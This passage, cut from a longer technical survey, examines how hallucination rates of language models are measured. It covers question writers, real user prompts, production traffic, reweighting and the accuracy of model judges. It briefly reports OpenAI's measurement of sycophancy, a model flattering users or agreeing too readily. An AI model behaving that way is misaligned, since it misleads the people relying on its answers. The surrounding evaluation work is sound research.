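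A question can also be hard but unhelpful because it is unlike what users ask. One PreciseWikiQA question asks where the film *Honeyland* ranked among the best foreign films of 2019 in an IndieWire survey of more than 300 critics. Only someone with the source page open would be likely to ask it.

### Models related to the writer

In PreciseWikiQA, Llama-3.1-70B writes the questions, supplies the reference answers and judges the responses, and four of the tested models are also Llama models. It might choose facts that Llama models have learned well, or give better judgments to responses phrased like its own.

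The results neither confirm nor rule out an advantage for Llama models. Llama models had four of the five lowest error rates on the questions they attempted, but three of those four also refused more than half of the questions. GPT-4o gave the most correct answers by a wide margin, so any advantage for Llama models was too small to put one of them first on that measure.

A proper test would have at least two writers. Let $r_{wm}$ be the error rate of model $m$ on questions by writer $w$. The combined advantage of models $A$ and $B$ on their own questions is

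$$(r_{BA}-r_{AA})+(r_{AB}-r_{BB}).$$

Suppose $A$ gets 30% of its own questions wrong and 35% of $B$'s, while $B$ gets 35% of its own wrong and 40% of $A$'s. Each model's error rate is 5 points higher on the other's questions, so the sum is 10 points. If one model's questions are harder for everyone, that difference in difficulty cancels out in the sum.

Bang and colleagues varied which model wrote the test material only for invented names. Mistral Nemo did best on names it had made up itself. But names from Llama-3.1-405B were harder than other names for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B itself, so a model doesn't always do better on its own material.

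The researchers tested their remedy of rotating three writing models by replacing one of them, GPT-4o, with Claude 3 Sonnet. The order of the three tested models stayed the same, which is reassuring but weak evidence, because the other two writers did not change and three models are too few to show much about a ranking. Using several writers also doesn't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for famous subjects.

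### Errors in the reference answers

People checked 250 of the PreciseWikiQA answers against the source text and found 243 correct (97.2%) and two partly correct. The paper lists 0.02% as unverifiable, which is less than one answer, but the remaining five answers would be 2%. With a sample this small, the true share of correct answers could be from about 94% to 99%.

This error rate is no worse than in tests written by people. OpenAI estimates about the same rate for SimpleQA, and Bang and colleagues also found incorrect answers in TruthfulQA. Errors at this level matter little for models that are wrong 40% of the time. But if 2.8% of the reference answers are bad, a perfect model that answered every question would get a hallucination rate of about 2.8%, so the test couldn't reliably rank models that get nearly everything right.

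The annotators also judged each answer only by the source text, so they wouldn't have caught an error in Wikipedia. The check didn't cover mistakes in how the test treats responses either. In one example from the instructions for detecting refusals, a chatbot disputes the claim that joining a team in 2014 was a turning point for the cyclist Anna van der Breggen, and adds that it could not find any information about this. The instructions classify the response as an attempted answer, so it would be graded and probably counted as a hallucination.

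### A separate question set for each kind of failure

If a model gives a wrong answer in PreciseWikiQA, it may lack the fact, have learned a wrong version of it, or have misread the question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to separate such causes by building a different set of questions for each:

- For knowledge errors, where a model has learned something false or outdated, they used common misconceptions and people who share a name.
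- For missing knowledge, they used fictional things, private information and news from March to November 2025, after most of the tested models' training data end. They also included questions from specialist fields.
- For reasoning errors, they used logic, mathematics, programming and summarising tasks that contain all the necessary information.
- For instruction errors, they set requirements such as a maximum length, a language or a list of forbidden words.

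The questions came from existing tests, human exams, real documents and model-written material. Cleaning reduced 33,334 candidates to 28,042. Language models then put the remaining questions into a standard form, looked for supporting evidence, assigned each one to a category and scored its quality, which left 14,582. Eighty experts reviewed these and kept 9,448.

"Hallucination" has an unusually broad meaning here, since the hallucination rate is 100% minus the score. A response that is too long counts as a hallucination, even if everything in it is true.

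| Model | Knowledge errors | Missing knowledge | Reasoning errors | Instruction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.8% | 6.4% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.8% | 5.6% | 24.7% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.8% | 6.2% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 14.0% | 54.5% | 23.4% |

Models rank differently in the four categories. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of 24 models on reasoning and instructions but 19th on missing knowledge. Rank correlations calculated from the published rates run from 0.26, between knowledge errors and instruction errors, to 0.68, between knowledge errors and reasoning errors. The categories therefore measure partly different things. The different rankings don't show that each category measures only one thing, because two mixed sets of questions can also rank models differently.

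Results within the categories suggest that each one mixes different kinds of questions. The missing-knowledge set includes StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and the instruction set includes 300 mathematical reasoning problems. Within the missing-knowledge set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 26% on the science questions from SciQ but at least 85% on every group of questions about fictional things.

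The weighting hides much of this difference because Wu and colleagues give the category's 22 groups equal weight. The 12 fictional groups contain 20% of the questions but make up 55% of the score. If every question counted equally, Gemini 3 Pro's rate for missing knowledge would rise from 12.8% to about 21.9%.

Wu and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on worked mathematical problems to see whether one kind of failure could improve without the others. Its error rate on mathematics fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but the rates rose from 43% to 67% for knowledge errors, from 12% to 30% for missing knowledge and from 35% to 62% for instruction errors. They see this as a trade-off between separate abilities, but the narrow training may have made the model worse at everything except mathematics. A change that affected one category and left the other three alone would be stronger evidence that the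 abilities are separate.

The missing-knowledge set will also become outdated. Its questions about 2025 news were meant to test whether a model admits that it doesn't know the answer, but newer models may have trained on that news, in which case the questions test whether they remember it.

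## Prompts taken from real use

Natural prompts are prompts that people wrote for their own purposes. They are often unclear or lack a single answer, unlike most questions that a model writes from Wikipedia pages. One chatbot user asked, in a long and tangled sentence, whether an object that falls 100 metres hits the ground with as much energy as an object gains when lifted 100 metres. Others say hello, ask what day it is, or paste in a paragraph and ask for better grammar.

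A tester can use a sample of natural prompts to learn how often people ask about each subject, which the makers of other tests have to guess. The sample will also contain spelling mistakes, questions too vague to have one answer, and follow-up questions.

Follow-up questions complicate the idea of a generator, because they depend on the model. If $x_1$ is a user's first message and $y_1$ the response, the second message comes from a distribution

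$$x_2\sim U(\cdot\mid x_1,y_1),$$

where $U$ describes how users react. Two models with the same users will therefore receive different second messages. For example, a model that makes obvious mistakes will get more corrections. A tester can show a recorded conversation to a new model, but the last message in it will still be a reaction to what the old model wrote.

Natural prompts lack reference answers, and the tester can't control their difficulty. Most may be so easy that the model rarely fails. Privacy also limits what anyone can publish. Public collections leave out names, and outsiders can't repeat a company's tests if it doesn't release its users' conversations.

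### Random and selected samples

To estimate the hallucination rate that users experience, a tester needs to know how likely each exchange was to enter the sample. In the simplest case every exchange has the same chance, and the rate in the sample is the estimate. Unequal chances are fine if the tester records them. With $N$ exchanges in total, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the sample $S$ includes exchange $i$, and let $h_i$ be 1 if its response is a hallucination and 0 if not. The estimate is

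$$\hat H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{h_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose a service handles 100,000 exchanges, of which 5,000 are medical. A tester checks 500 medical exchanges (10% of them) and finds 50 hallucinations, then checks 950 of the others (1%) and finds 19. Each hallucination found in the medical sample represents 10 across the service, and each one found in the other sample represents 100, so the estimated total is 500 + 1,900 = 2,400, or 2.4% of exchanges. Without this weighting, the rate would be 69 out of 1,450, or 4.8%.

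The correction is impossible if some exchanges could not have been selected or if nobody knows the chances of selection. A set of conversations that users complained about has this problem. Even a random sample describes only the service and period it came from.

### AuthenHallu

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) introduced AuthenHallu, a set of 400 real conversations with hallucinations labelled by hand. They built it to test hallucination detectors, because most existing sets contain errors that a model made on request or in simulated conversations.

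The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of one million conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Ren and colleagues selected them as follows:

1. Keep English conversations with exactly two exchanges. Remove duplicates, unsafe or redacted text, and conversations with messages shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. About 48,000 conversations remained.
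2. Use a program to group the conversations by the subject of the first message. Drop groups about writing stories or code, which are hard to judge objectively. About 25,600 conversations in 24 groups remained.
3. Take the conversations nearest the centre of each group, in proportion to its size.

The result keeps the 24 topics in proportion but isn't a random sample. Unusual questions far from the centre of their group could not be selected, so reweighting can't recover the hallucination rate for the whole collection. Removing redacted text probably also removed many questions about particular people, about whom models often invent facts.

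Three people labelled the first 200 conversations, and one of them labelled the rest. They found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses (31.4%) and in 163 of the 400 conversations (40.8%). If hallucinations in a conversation's two responses were independent, about 53% of conversations would have contained at least one. The observed share is lower because hallucinations tended to occur in the same conversations, so the 800 responses contain about as much information as 510 independent ones.

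The study defined hallucination broadly. Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the user's message, and 9 with the conversation or the response itself. In one of the 85, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the model described the drug instead, which other studies might call an evasion. Counting only conflicts with facts gives a rate of 19.6%. The annotators also disagreed fairly often about whether a response was a hallucination. Their agreement score was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

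| Topic of the first message | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Maths and numbers | 60% |
| Dates and time | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Medicine and health | 36% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
| Humour and jokes | 0% |

These rates are imprecise because the average topic has only about 33 exchanges. At that size, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of at least 17 percentage points. Common words in the dates group include "today", "yesterday" and "tomorrow", so some users were probably asking for the current date, which a model doesn't have unless its prompt includes it. This may explain the high rate for dates.

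The overall rate says little about current chatbots. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, produced 46% of the conversations, while GPT-4 produced five.

### Language models as judges of real conversations

Ren and colleagues then asked six newer models to label each exchange, without web access or examples. In the table, precision is the share of responses flagged by the model that the annotators had labelled as hallucinations, recall is the share of the annotators' hallucinations that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two. The last column, calculated from the others, is the hallucination rate a tester would report by trusting the model's labels. The annotators' rate was 31.4%.

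| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 63.9% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.9% | 72.1% | 61.7% | 42% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.9% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 49.0% | 51.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 45.8% | 50.8% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.0% | 27.9% | 38.5% | 14% |

These results are poor. A judge that flagged every response would get an F1 of 48%, which is higher than Mistral-7B's. Letting several models vote did not beat the best single model, and showing the judge the earlier exchange raised the top score only to 64.3%. However, the annotators' average F1 against one another was 73.8%, so part of the shortfall is because people find it hard to agree on the labels.

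Qwen-3-32B's estimate of the overall rate would be almost exactly right, but only because the 89 hallucinations it missed nearly cancel out the 94 good responses it wrongly flagged. Those 94 were about 17% of the good responses. If it made mistakes at the same rates on traffic with a true hallucination rate of 5%, its estimate would be about 19.5%. A judge can therefore estimate the rate accurately on a set with many hallucinations and still greatly overstate it on ordinary traffic, where they are rarer.

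### Two earlier uses of chat logs

HaluEval-Wild and WildHallucinations are older test sets that also started from real conversations. HaluEval-Wild selected user queries that were likely to make models fail. Its prompts are natural, but this selection raises the error rate by an unknown amount.

WildHallucinations took the names of things that users had mentioned and asked about each in standard wording. This keeps some of the variety in the topics people talk about but loses what they wanted to know. Someone who mentions a programming library probably wants help with code, while a standard question would ask for a description of the library. The results from both sets are for models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither set can be used to estimate how often users encounter hallucinations.

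### OpenAI's tests on production-like prompts

A company that runs a chatbot can test its models on prompts much closer to what its users send. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test on prompts "representative of real ChatGPT production conversations". OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the prompts or how many it used, so readers can't tell how close the set is to a random sample.

The models could browse the web. A language model judge, also with web access, extracted factual claims from each response and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI reports the results in the card's figure *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

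| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The two rates measure different errors. gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response, so if its errors had been independent, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most of its errors must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

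People who checked the judge's work agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to find more real errors than the people did. But the judge flagged at most about 13% of any model's claims. If the checked claims had been typical, people would have rejected at least 12% of them that the judge did not flag, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account. The checked claims probably included an unusually large share of suspected errors, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary claims remains unclear.

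OpenAI also used two public sets of fact-seeking prompts: LongFact, which GPT-4 wrote, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. o3 listed the claims in each response to these prompts, then checked them online in batches of ten. The table shows the results from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* alongside those from the production-like test and SimpleQA.

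| Test | What the rate counts | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-like, browsing on | Claims with any error | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| LongFact and FActScore, browsing on | Wrong claims | 0.7–1.0% | 4.5–5.7% |
| LongFact and FActScore, browsing off | Wrong claims | 1.1–3.7% | 5.9–24.2% |
| SimpleQA, browsing off | Wrong answers, of all questions | 40% | 46% |

On LongFact and FActScore, OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3, whether browsing was on or off.

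With browsing on, both models made more errors on production-like prompts than on the public ones. Real requests may be harder to answer accurately than requests for well-documented facts. The difference might also come from the judging, since the production test explicitly counted minor errors, while the public tests had the judge mark each claim true, false or unsure. Both the prompts and the judging differed between the tests, so these figures can't separate their effects.

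The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking also varies by test. The error rate of o3 was 2.8 times that of gpt-5-thinking on production-like prompts, about six times on the public prompts with browsing, and 1.15 times on SimpleQA.

Figures for production-like prompts may not be comparable even between two of OpenAI's own cards. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, the later card for GPT-5.2 gave GPT-5 Thinking an error rate of 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the original card. If these numbers are right, the claim rate fell while the response rate rose. A change in the prompts, the judge or the way of counting claims is more likely to explain this than a change in the model. Comparisons within one card are safer. In the later card, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly better than GPT-5 Thinking, with errors in 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses.

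### Conversations that users flagged

On 5 May 2026, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts, according to AI Tools Verified's *OpenAI updates GPT‑5.5 Instant with fewer hallucinations and new controls* (2026). On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, the reduction in inaccurate claims was 37.3%, according to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a database of company claims. Without absolute rates, it's hard to know how much these reductions matter to users. A reduction of 52.5% could take a rate from 20% to 9.5%, or from 1% to just under 0.5%.

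OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also uses flagged conversations. OpenAI measured how often a new response contained any error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings that give the model little time to reason. OpenAI doesn't name the judge or specify whether browsing was on. It expects the error rates to be much higher than in production and warns against reading them as production rates.

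The comparison between models may be skewed too, because the set consists of conversations in which earlier models made mistakes. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of those models, the set includes prompts chosen for its failures but none chosen for Astra's, which would exaggerate the improvement. Users also report only the errors they notice, so a wrong date in a familiar story is more likely to end up in the set than a plausible mistake about an unfamiliar disease.

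A selected set of prompts can still reveal a real improvement. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI measured sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) in two ways. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke it, gpt-5-main's score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In a random sample of live responses, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The two methods showed similar relative reductions, but this is a single case, and sycophancy is a different behaviour from hallucination.

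### Replaying a random sample

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a way to estimate rates in production before a model's release. OpenAI drew a uniform random sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, after excluding conversations with images or other media and those from users who don't allow this use of their data. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote a new final response for each conversation, and a program labelled the results.

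OpenAI used this method to forecast how often the model would produce content that its policies forbid. The forecast for harassment was about 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns. As a check, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite its own final responses and compared the rates with those in the original conversations. The two rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.2.

The same approach could forecast hallucination rates if the automatic judge were accurate enough. It would not fully solve the problem of follow-up questions, because everything before the final response still comes from conversations with the older model.

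### How many prompts a low rate requires

Suppose a tester expects a hallucination rate of about 1% and wants to estimate it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. If $p$ is the expected rate and $d$ the margin, the number of independent prompts needed is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{3.84\times 0.01\times 0.99}{0.005^2}\approx 1{,}520.$$

The tester would expect to find about 15 hallucinations. If each response took ten minutes to check, the work would take about 250 hours. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point would require 25 times as many prompts, or about 38,000.

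The calculation assumes independent exchanges. If the tester used two exchanges from each conversation and errors occurred together as often as in AuthenHallu, the sample would need about 2,400 exchanges. The calculation also assumes a perfect judge, and adding prompts wouldn't correct a judge's mistakes.

These numbers help explain why developers compare models on difficult conversations. In a random sample, most of the effort goes into checking responses that contain no errors.

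### Checking whether test prompts resemble real ones

Researchers who can't use real traffic can write natural-looking prompts and look for evidence that people write similar ones. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues did this in *HACK* (2025), a study of hallucinations that occur even though the model can produce the right answer. They asked three open models each trivia question six times and kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then put different text before each question and counted how often the model's answer became wrong.

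| Text before the question | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to be realistic | 7.1% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 8.2% | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Request in the style of a character | 9.0% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Story about students who only need to pass a test, with spelling mistakes | 9.0% | 13.9% | 12.3% |

These rates are for the Natural Questions dataset. They were lower on TriviaQA, at about 4% to 6%. The realistic text usually caused the fewest errors, but not by much, so the effect doesn't depend on strange or manipulative wording.

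To support the claim of realism, Simhi and colleagues searched LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, another collection of about a million real conversations, for similar phrasing. They give four examples from WildChat, including "Hi, can you help me with some math?" One of their own prompts was "Could you help me with some tricky question?"

The examples show that people write such prompts, but not how often. Four matches in a million conversations would be 0.0004%, while a phrase like "can you help me" might open one conversation in fifty, and the search results are compatible with either rate. To estimate the share, a researcher could count the similar messages in a random sample of 1,000 first messages. If 20 matched, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3%.

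Even a common phrase would not make the whole prompt typical. Of the four users, one wanted help with a riddle, two with mathematics and one with definitions for a thesis, while the test attached its phrases to trivia questions, added a solved example and allowed only a few tokens for the answer. Of the 56 prompts in the realistic category, only four were requests for help like those in the search results. Another 51 were a set of formal instructions that begins "You are a knowledgeable assistant" and 50 automatic paraphrases of it, and the last was the story about the students. The main results use ten of the 56.

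Simhi and colleagues also had four people rate how neutral the phrasing seemed, from 1 (very neutral) to 5 (very leading). The study's prompts averaged 2.56, compared with 3.60 for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. This is evidence that the wording didn't push the model towards a particular answer, but a prompt can be neutral and still be something no user would write. A more direct check of realism would be to mix complete test prompts with randomly chosen real messages and ask people to tell them apart.

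## Comparing hallucination rates from different generators

Few testers have access to real conversations, so most draw conclusions about users from other kinds of prompts. A model's hallucination rate on those prompts will rarely match its rate in real conversations. The test may also mislead someone choosing between two models, because the model that hallucinates less on one kind of prompt may hallucinate more on another.

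Suppose models A and B answer the familiar, obscure and invented questions from the example in the first section, and the three testers mix the questions in the same proportions as before.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 1% | 3% |
| Obscure facts | 20% | 35% |
| Invented things | 80% | 10% |
| User-like mix (90/9/1) | 3.5% | 5.95% |
| Benchmark (40/50/10) | 18.4% | 19.7% |
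| Invented-entity test (0/0/100) | 80% | 10% |

Model A is better for users, while B is far better on questions about invented things. A does slightly better on the benchmark, but only because the benchmark's builder happened to make 10% of the questions about invented things. If that share were 12%, with the other two kinds of question in the same ratio, B would have the lower hallucination rate, at 19.5% to A's 19.8%.

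If $G_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the test, and $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the two models' rates in that group, the difference between their overall rates is

$$H(A,G)-H(B,G)=\sum_g G_g\,(a_g-b_g).$$

The differences in brackets are −2, −15 and +70 percentage points. Because their signs differ, some mixes favour A and others favour B. A ranking holds for every mix of these groups only if one model is at least as good as the other in each group. If users ask ten familiar questions for every obscure one, A has the lower hallucination rate until questions about invented things make up about 4.3% of the total.

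Kalai and colleagues produced a real reversal by changing only the instructions. In a revised version of their paper, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they gave four models the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, once unchanged and once with a note that abstaining would earn half the credit of a correct answer. The table shows the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

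| Model | Question alone | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Gemini ranks first with or without the note, but the order of the other three models reverses when the note is added. With this many questions, chance is unlikely to explain why Claude beats Grok without the note and loses to it with the note, though GPT-5's place between them is less certain. The published scores imply that, without the note, Claude abstained on about a third of the questions and Grok on about 4%, so Grok probably had more to gain from an instruction that rewards abstaining. Kalai and colleagues ran every model at its default settings and warn that this is not a controlled comparison of models, so the experiment is better evidence about prompts than about which model to choose.

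### Reweighting the results

A tester who knows how the test prompts differ from the target distribution can sometimes correct for the difference. Let $T$ be the target distribution, $G$ the generator, and $r(x)$ the probability that the model hallucinates on prompt $x$. The rate under the target is

$$H(M,T)=\sum_x T(x)\,r(x)=\sum_x G(x)\,\frac{T(x)}{G(x)}\,r(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over prompts from $G$, with each result multiplied by $T(x)/G(x)$. Prompts that are more common among users than in the test count for more, and the others count for less.

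In the example, the benchmark contains 400 familiar, 500 obscure and 100 invented questions. To match the user-like mix, the weights are 90/40 = 2.25, 9/50 = 0.18 and 1/10 = 0.1. Model A would hallucinate on about 4, 100 and 80 of the questions, so its weighted total is

$$4\times 2.25+100\times 0.18+80\times 0.1=9+18+8=35,$$

or 3.5% of 1,000, which is its rate for users. The same calculation gives 5.95% for B.

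Unequal weights usually make an estimate less precise. A common rule of thumb gives the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{400\times 2.25^2+500\times 0.18^2+100\times 0.1^2}\approx 490.$$

By this rule, the 1,000 benchmark results have an effective size of about 490, meaning they should be about as precise as 490 results from the user-like mix. But the rule uses only the weights and assumes that results vary equally in every group. Model A almost always gets familiar questions right, so its results vary least where the weights are largest. The standard error of its reweighted rate is 0.48 percentage points, compared with 0.58 for 1,000 prompts from the user-like mix. Model B's standard errors are 0.79 and 0.75 points, respectively. The benchmark is therefore about as precise here as sampling 1,000 prompts directly from the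 user-like mix.

The rule is more useful as a warning about extreme weights. If only 10 of the 1,000 benchmark questions were familiar, each would have a weight of 90, and the effective sample size would be about 12. One hallucination among those ten answers would add 9 percentage points to the estimated rate. Usually none of the ten would contain a hallucination, and the estimate would be too low.

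The tester also has to know the target shares. A log of real messages can supply them, even if it is too old for measuring current models' accuracy. AuthenHallu's source conversations date from 2023, for example, but a tester could still sort them by topic. Sorting messages takes much less work than checking facts because it doesn't involve the responses. If 1% of a sample of 1,000 messages were about invented things, that estimate would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which would add roughly 0.25 points of uncertainty to A's overall rate.

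### When reweighting fails

Reweighting requires shared coverage, meaning that every kind of prompt in the target must have some chance of appearing in the test. A group with no results cannot be reweighted. If the benchmark had no obscure questions, a tester would know only that A's rate for users was between 1.7% (if A never hallucinated on obscure questions) and 10.7% (if it always did). Real tests often have gaps like this; a set of single questions, for instance, has no follow-up messages.

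Nobody can calculate $T(x)$ for an individual message, so testers assign weights to whole groups. This gives the right answer only if, within each group, the model's average hallucination rate is also the same on the test's prompts as on the users' prompts.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of hallucination in programming tasks, gives an example of a group that is too broad. Some of its 270 prompts refer to software components that do not exist. The table shows how often 17 models made something up in response, in each programming environment.

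| Invented component | All models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm packages (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crates | 87% | 84% |
| C headers | 76% | 68% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI modules (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java APIs | 33% | 15% |

A tester who treated "invented components" as one group and gave the six environments equal weight would report 69%. For a company that writes only Java, this would be about twice the right figure. With the largest models, the reported figure would be about four times the right one (59% against 15%).

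The table covers only twelve npm prompts and ten crate prompts, so part of the difference between environments may come from the particular names. Results also varied a lot between prompts, with every model hallucinating on 11 of the 270 and none on 10 others. Testing more models makes the average for each prompt more precise but doesn't add prompts, so the ranking of environments is less certain than the use of 17 models might suggest.

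Narrower groups make equal rates more plausible but leave fewer results in each group. A tester who divided 1,000 prompts by six environments, three levels of difficulty and four wordings would have 72 groups with about 14 prompts each. At that size, a rate of 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. It is therefore sensible to divide prompts by the factors that change the rate most, which a tester can identify only by measuring their effects.

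### Why random tokens can't stand in for user prompts

A random-token generator could produce any question of the chosen length that a user might type, so in theory reweighting should work.

The weights make this useless in practice. With a probability of about $10^{-94}$ for each 20-token prompt, a question that makes up one in a million user messages would have a weight of

$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-94}}=10^{88}.$$

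Almost all random prompts would have a weight close to zero. A tester could draw a billion of them without getting one that a user would plausibly send, and the reweighted hallucination rate would be practically 0% for any model. The method is still right on average over endless repetitions, but only because extremely rare draws would produce estimates large enough to offset all the near-zero ones.

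Treating meaningless strings as one group of prompts among several does little to help estimate a model's overall hallucination rate, because few user messages are meaningless. If 0.1% of messages were accidental gibberish and a model hallucinated on 40% of them, they would add 0.04 percentage points to its overall rate, and the test would not measure how often it hallucinated on the other 99.9%.

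Random prompts might still rank models correctly if some general habit, such as a willingness to admit confusion, affected a model's responses to every kind of prompt. The mathematics does not rule this out. Testing it would require giving the same models both random and natural prompts.

### Direct comparisons

No study appears to have given the same models random-token, model-written and natural prompts and used one judge for all three. Such a study would answer many of these questions. The closest comparisons cover two kinds of prompt.

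*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested how often five frontier models recommend software packages that don't exist. Some prompts came from a curated set of Stack Overflow questions, which programmers had asked for their own purposes, and language models wrote the others. The two sets are easy to compare because the same check, whether a package exists, works for both. Every model hallucinated more on the model-written prompts.

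The paper suggests that model-written prompts may drift away from the training data and reveal failures that programmers' own questions do not. Alternatively, the model that wrote the prompts may have asked for more obscure kinds of software, in which case the difference would come from the subject of the prompts rather than from who wrote them. Agreement among the five tested models is weaker evidence than it looks because they all received the same prompts, so a few unusually hard model-written requests would raise all five rates together.

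The result doesn't show that model-written prompts generally overstate hallucination. When Gill and colleagues used language models to rewrite two reading tests, the new questions were easier than the ones people had written. Whether model-written prompts are harder or easier seems to depend on the task and on the questions the model writes.

Refusals also complicate comparisons in the study. One model refused 31.51% of the prompts. These refusals lowered its hallucination rate per response but were not counted in its rate per package mentioned, so the model ranked differently on the two measures. The prompts it answered may not have been typical of the whole set.

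Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, compared "realistic" prompts with stress tests. Their study first appeared in May, but an August version replaced all of its results. A program made both kinds of prompt by filling in templates:

- The 217 realistic prompts combine a field, a task and a topic on which the evidence is uncertain. One asks for the current consensus on reproducibility problems in recent scientific studies, with established facts clearly separated from uncertain claims.
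- The 93 stress prompts ask for help with something invented. One tells the model to assume that a 2017 Geneva Protocol legalised predictive sentencing worldwide and to add technical detail.

Each prompt went through three copies of Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. The first had instructions to answer with full confidence and avoid disclaimers, and the other two revised its response. A fourth copy judged the results. Three people then labelled the final responses to the stress prompts. By majority vote, 10 of the 93 responses (10.8%) still presented the invented thing as real, 60.2% denied that it existed or said that it could not be verified, and 29.0% discussed the topic without addressing whether the thing existed. The annotators disagreed considerably, and the share that each labelled as presenting the thing as real ranged from 6.5% to 19.4%.

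Nobody labelled the responses to the realistic prompts, so the study has no hallucination rate for them to compare with the 10.8%. The only measures it has for both sets are automatic scores. One of these, contextualisation, tracked the human labels. It measures how clearly a response addresses whether the thing in question is real or well supported. Gosmar and Dahl repeated the scoring with improved instructions and models from two other companies. The table shows how much the contextualisation score changed between the first response and the last.

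| Judge | Realistic prompts | Stress prompts | All 310 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (original instructions) | +0.128 | +0.378 | +0.203 |
| Gemma 4 | −0.111 | +0.274 | +0.005 |
| Qwen 3 | −0.082 | +0.200 | +0.002 |

With all three judges, the revisions improved scores on the stress prompts. On the realistic prompts, scores improved with the original judge but got worse with the other two. For Gemma and Qwen, whether the system appears to work overall therefore depends on the share of stress prompts. Their overall figures are close to zero only because that share happened to be 30%. At 20%, Gemma's overall change would be −0.03, and at 50% it would be +0.08.

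The judge mattered just as much for the density of factual claims. On the same responses, this score fell by 0.006 with the original judge and by 0.181 with Gemma. Reweighting can't correct a difference like this, so rates from two studies with different judges may differ even if their prompts match.

This is weak evidence about how real and artificial prompts compare. The realistic prompts are also constructed, and many of them ask the model to point out uncertainty, which users rarely do. Some stress prompts ask for the opposite, such as a confident memo that never admits doubt. The two sets therefore differ in their instructions as well as in whether their subjects exist. The stress prompts also reuse 16 invented claims, so they provide much less information than 93 independent prompts would.

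Another problem is that the system saved time by reusing earlier responses to similar prompts. It did this for 143 of the 310 first responses and 154 of the final ones. Gosmar and Dahl have not checked whether the reused text suited its new prompt, so some of the final responses may answer a slightly different question.

### Whether detectors transfer

The same difficulty affects hallucination detectors. A developer might tune one on planted errors and then use it on a chatbot's own mistakes. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination detection, sort test sets by where their errors come from:

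- In a natural set, models write responses to an ordinary task, and annotators look for errors afterwards. RAGTruth is an example.
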